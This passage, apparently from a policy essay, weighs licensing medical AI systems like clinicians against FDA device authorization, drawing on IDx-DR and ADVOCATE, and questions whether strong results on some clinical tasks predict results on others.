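Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call Bressman's plan "a clever thought experiment". They agree that a licence could be more flexible than FDA clearance for systems with many uses. But they expect that some central body will still have to assess each model's potential for harm before anyone uses it, and they doubt whether medical boards could develop the expertise. They also consider existing rules adequate for many single-purpose AI tools.

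IDx-DR supports them on the last point. FDA could demand a trial of one defined task, judge the results once for the whole country and deal directly with the manufacturer. A state board that normally investigates physicians would have struggled to do the same. FDA did not require routine accuracy checks afterwards, but it could do so without licensing the software as a practitioner. ADVOCATE shows that developers of a system with many functions can at least try to get it authorized as a device.

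The best argument for licensing is that a language model might perform a hundred clinical tasks, and no company will run a hundred trials. But a board that tests each task separately faces the same hundred tasks. Licensing saves effort only if good results on some tasks predict good results on the others. That assumption is shaky even for people, since many residents finish their training without being ready to do every task alone. Nobody has yet shown that it holds better for software.
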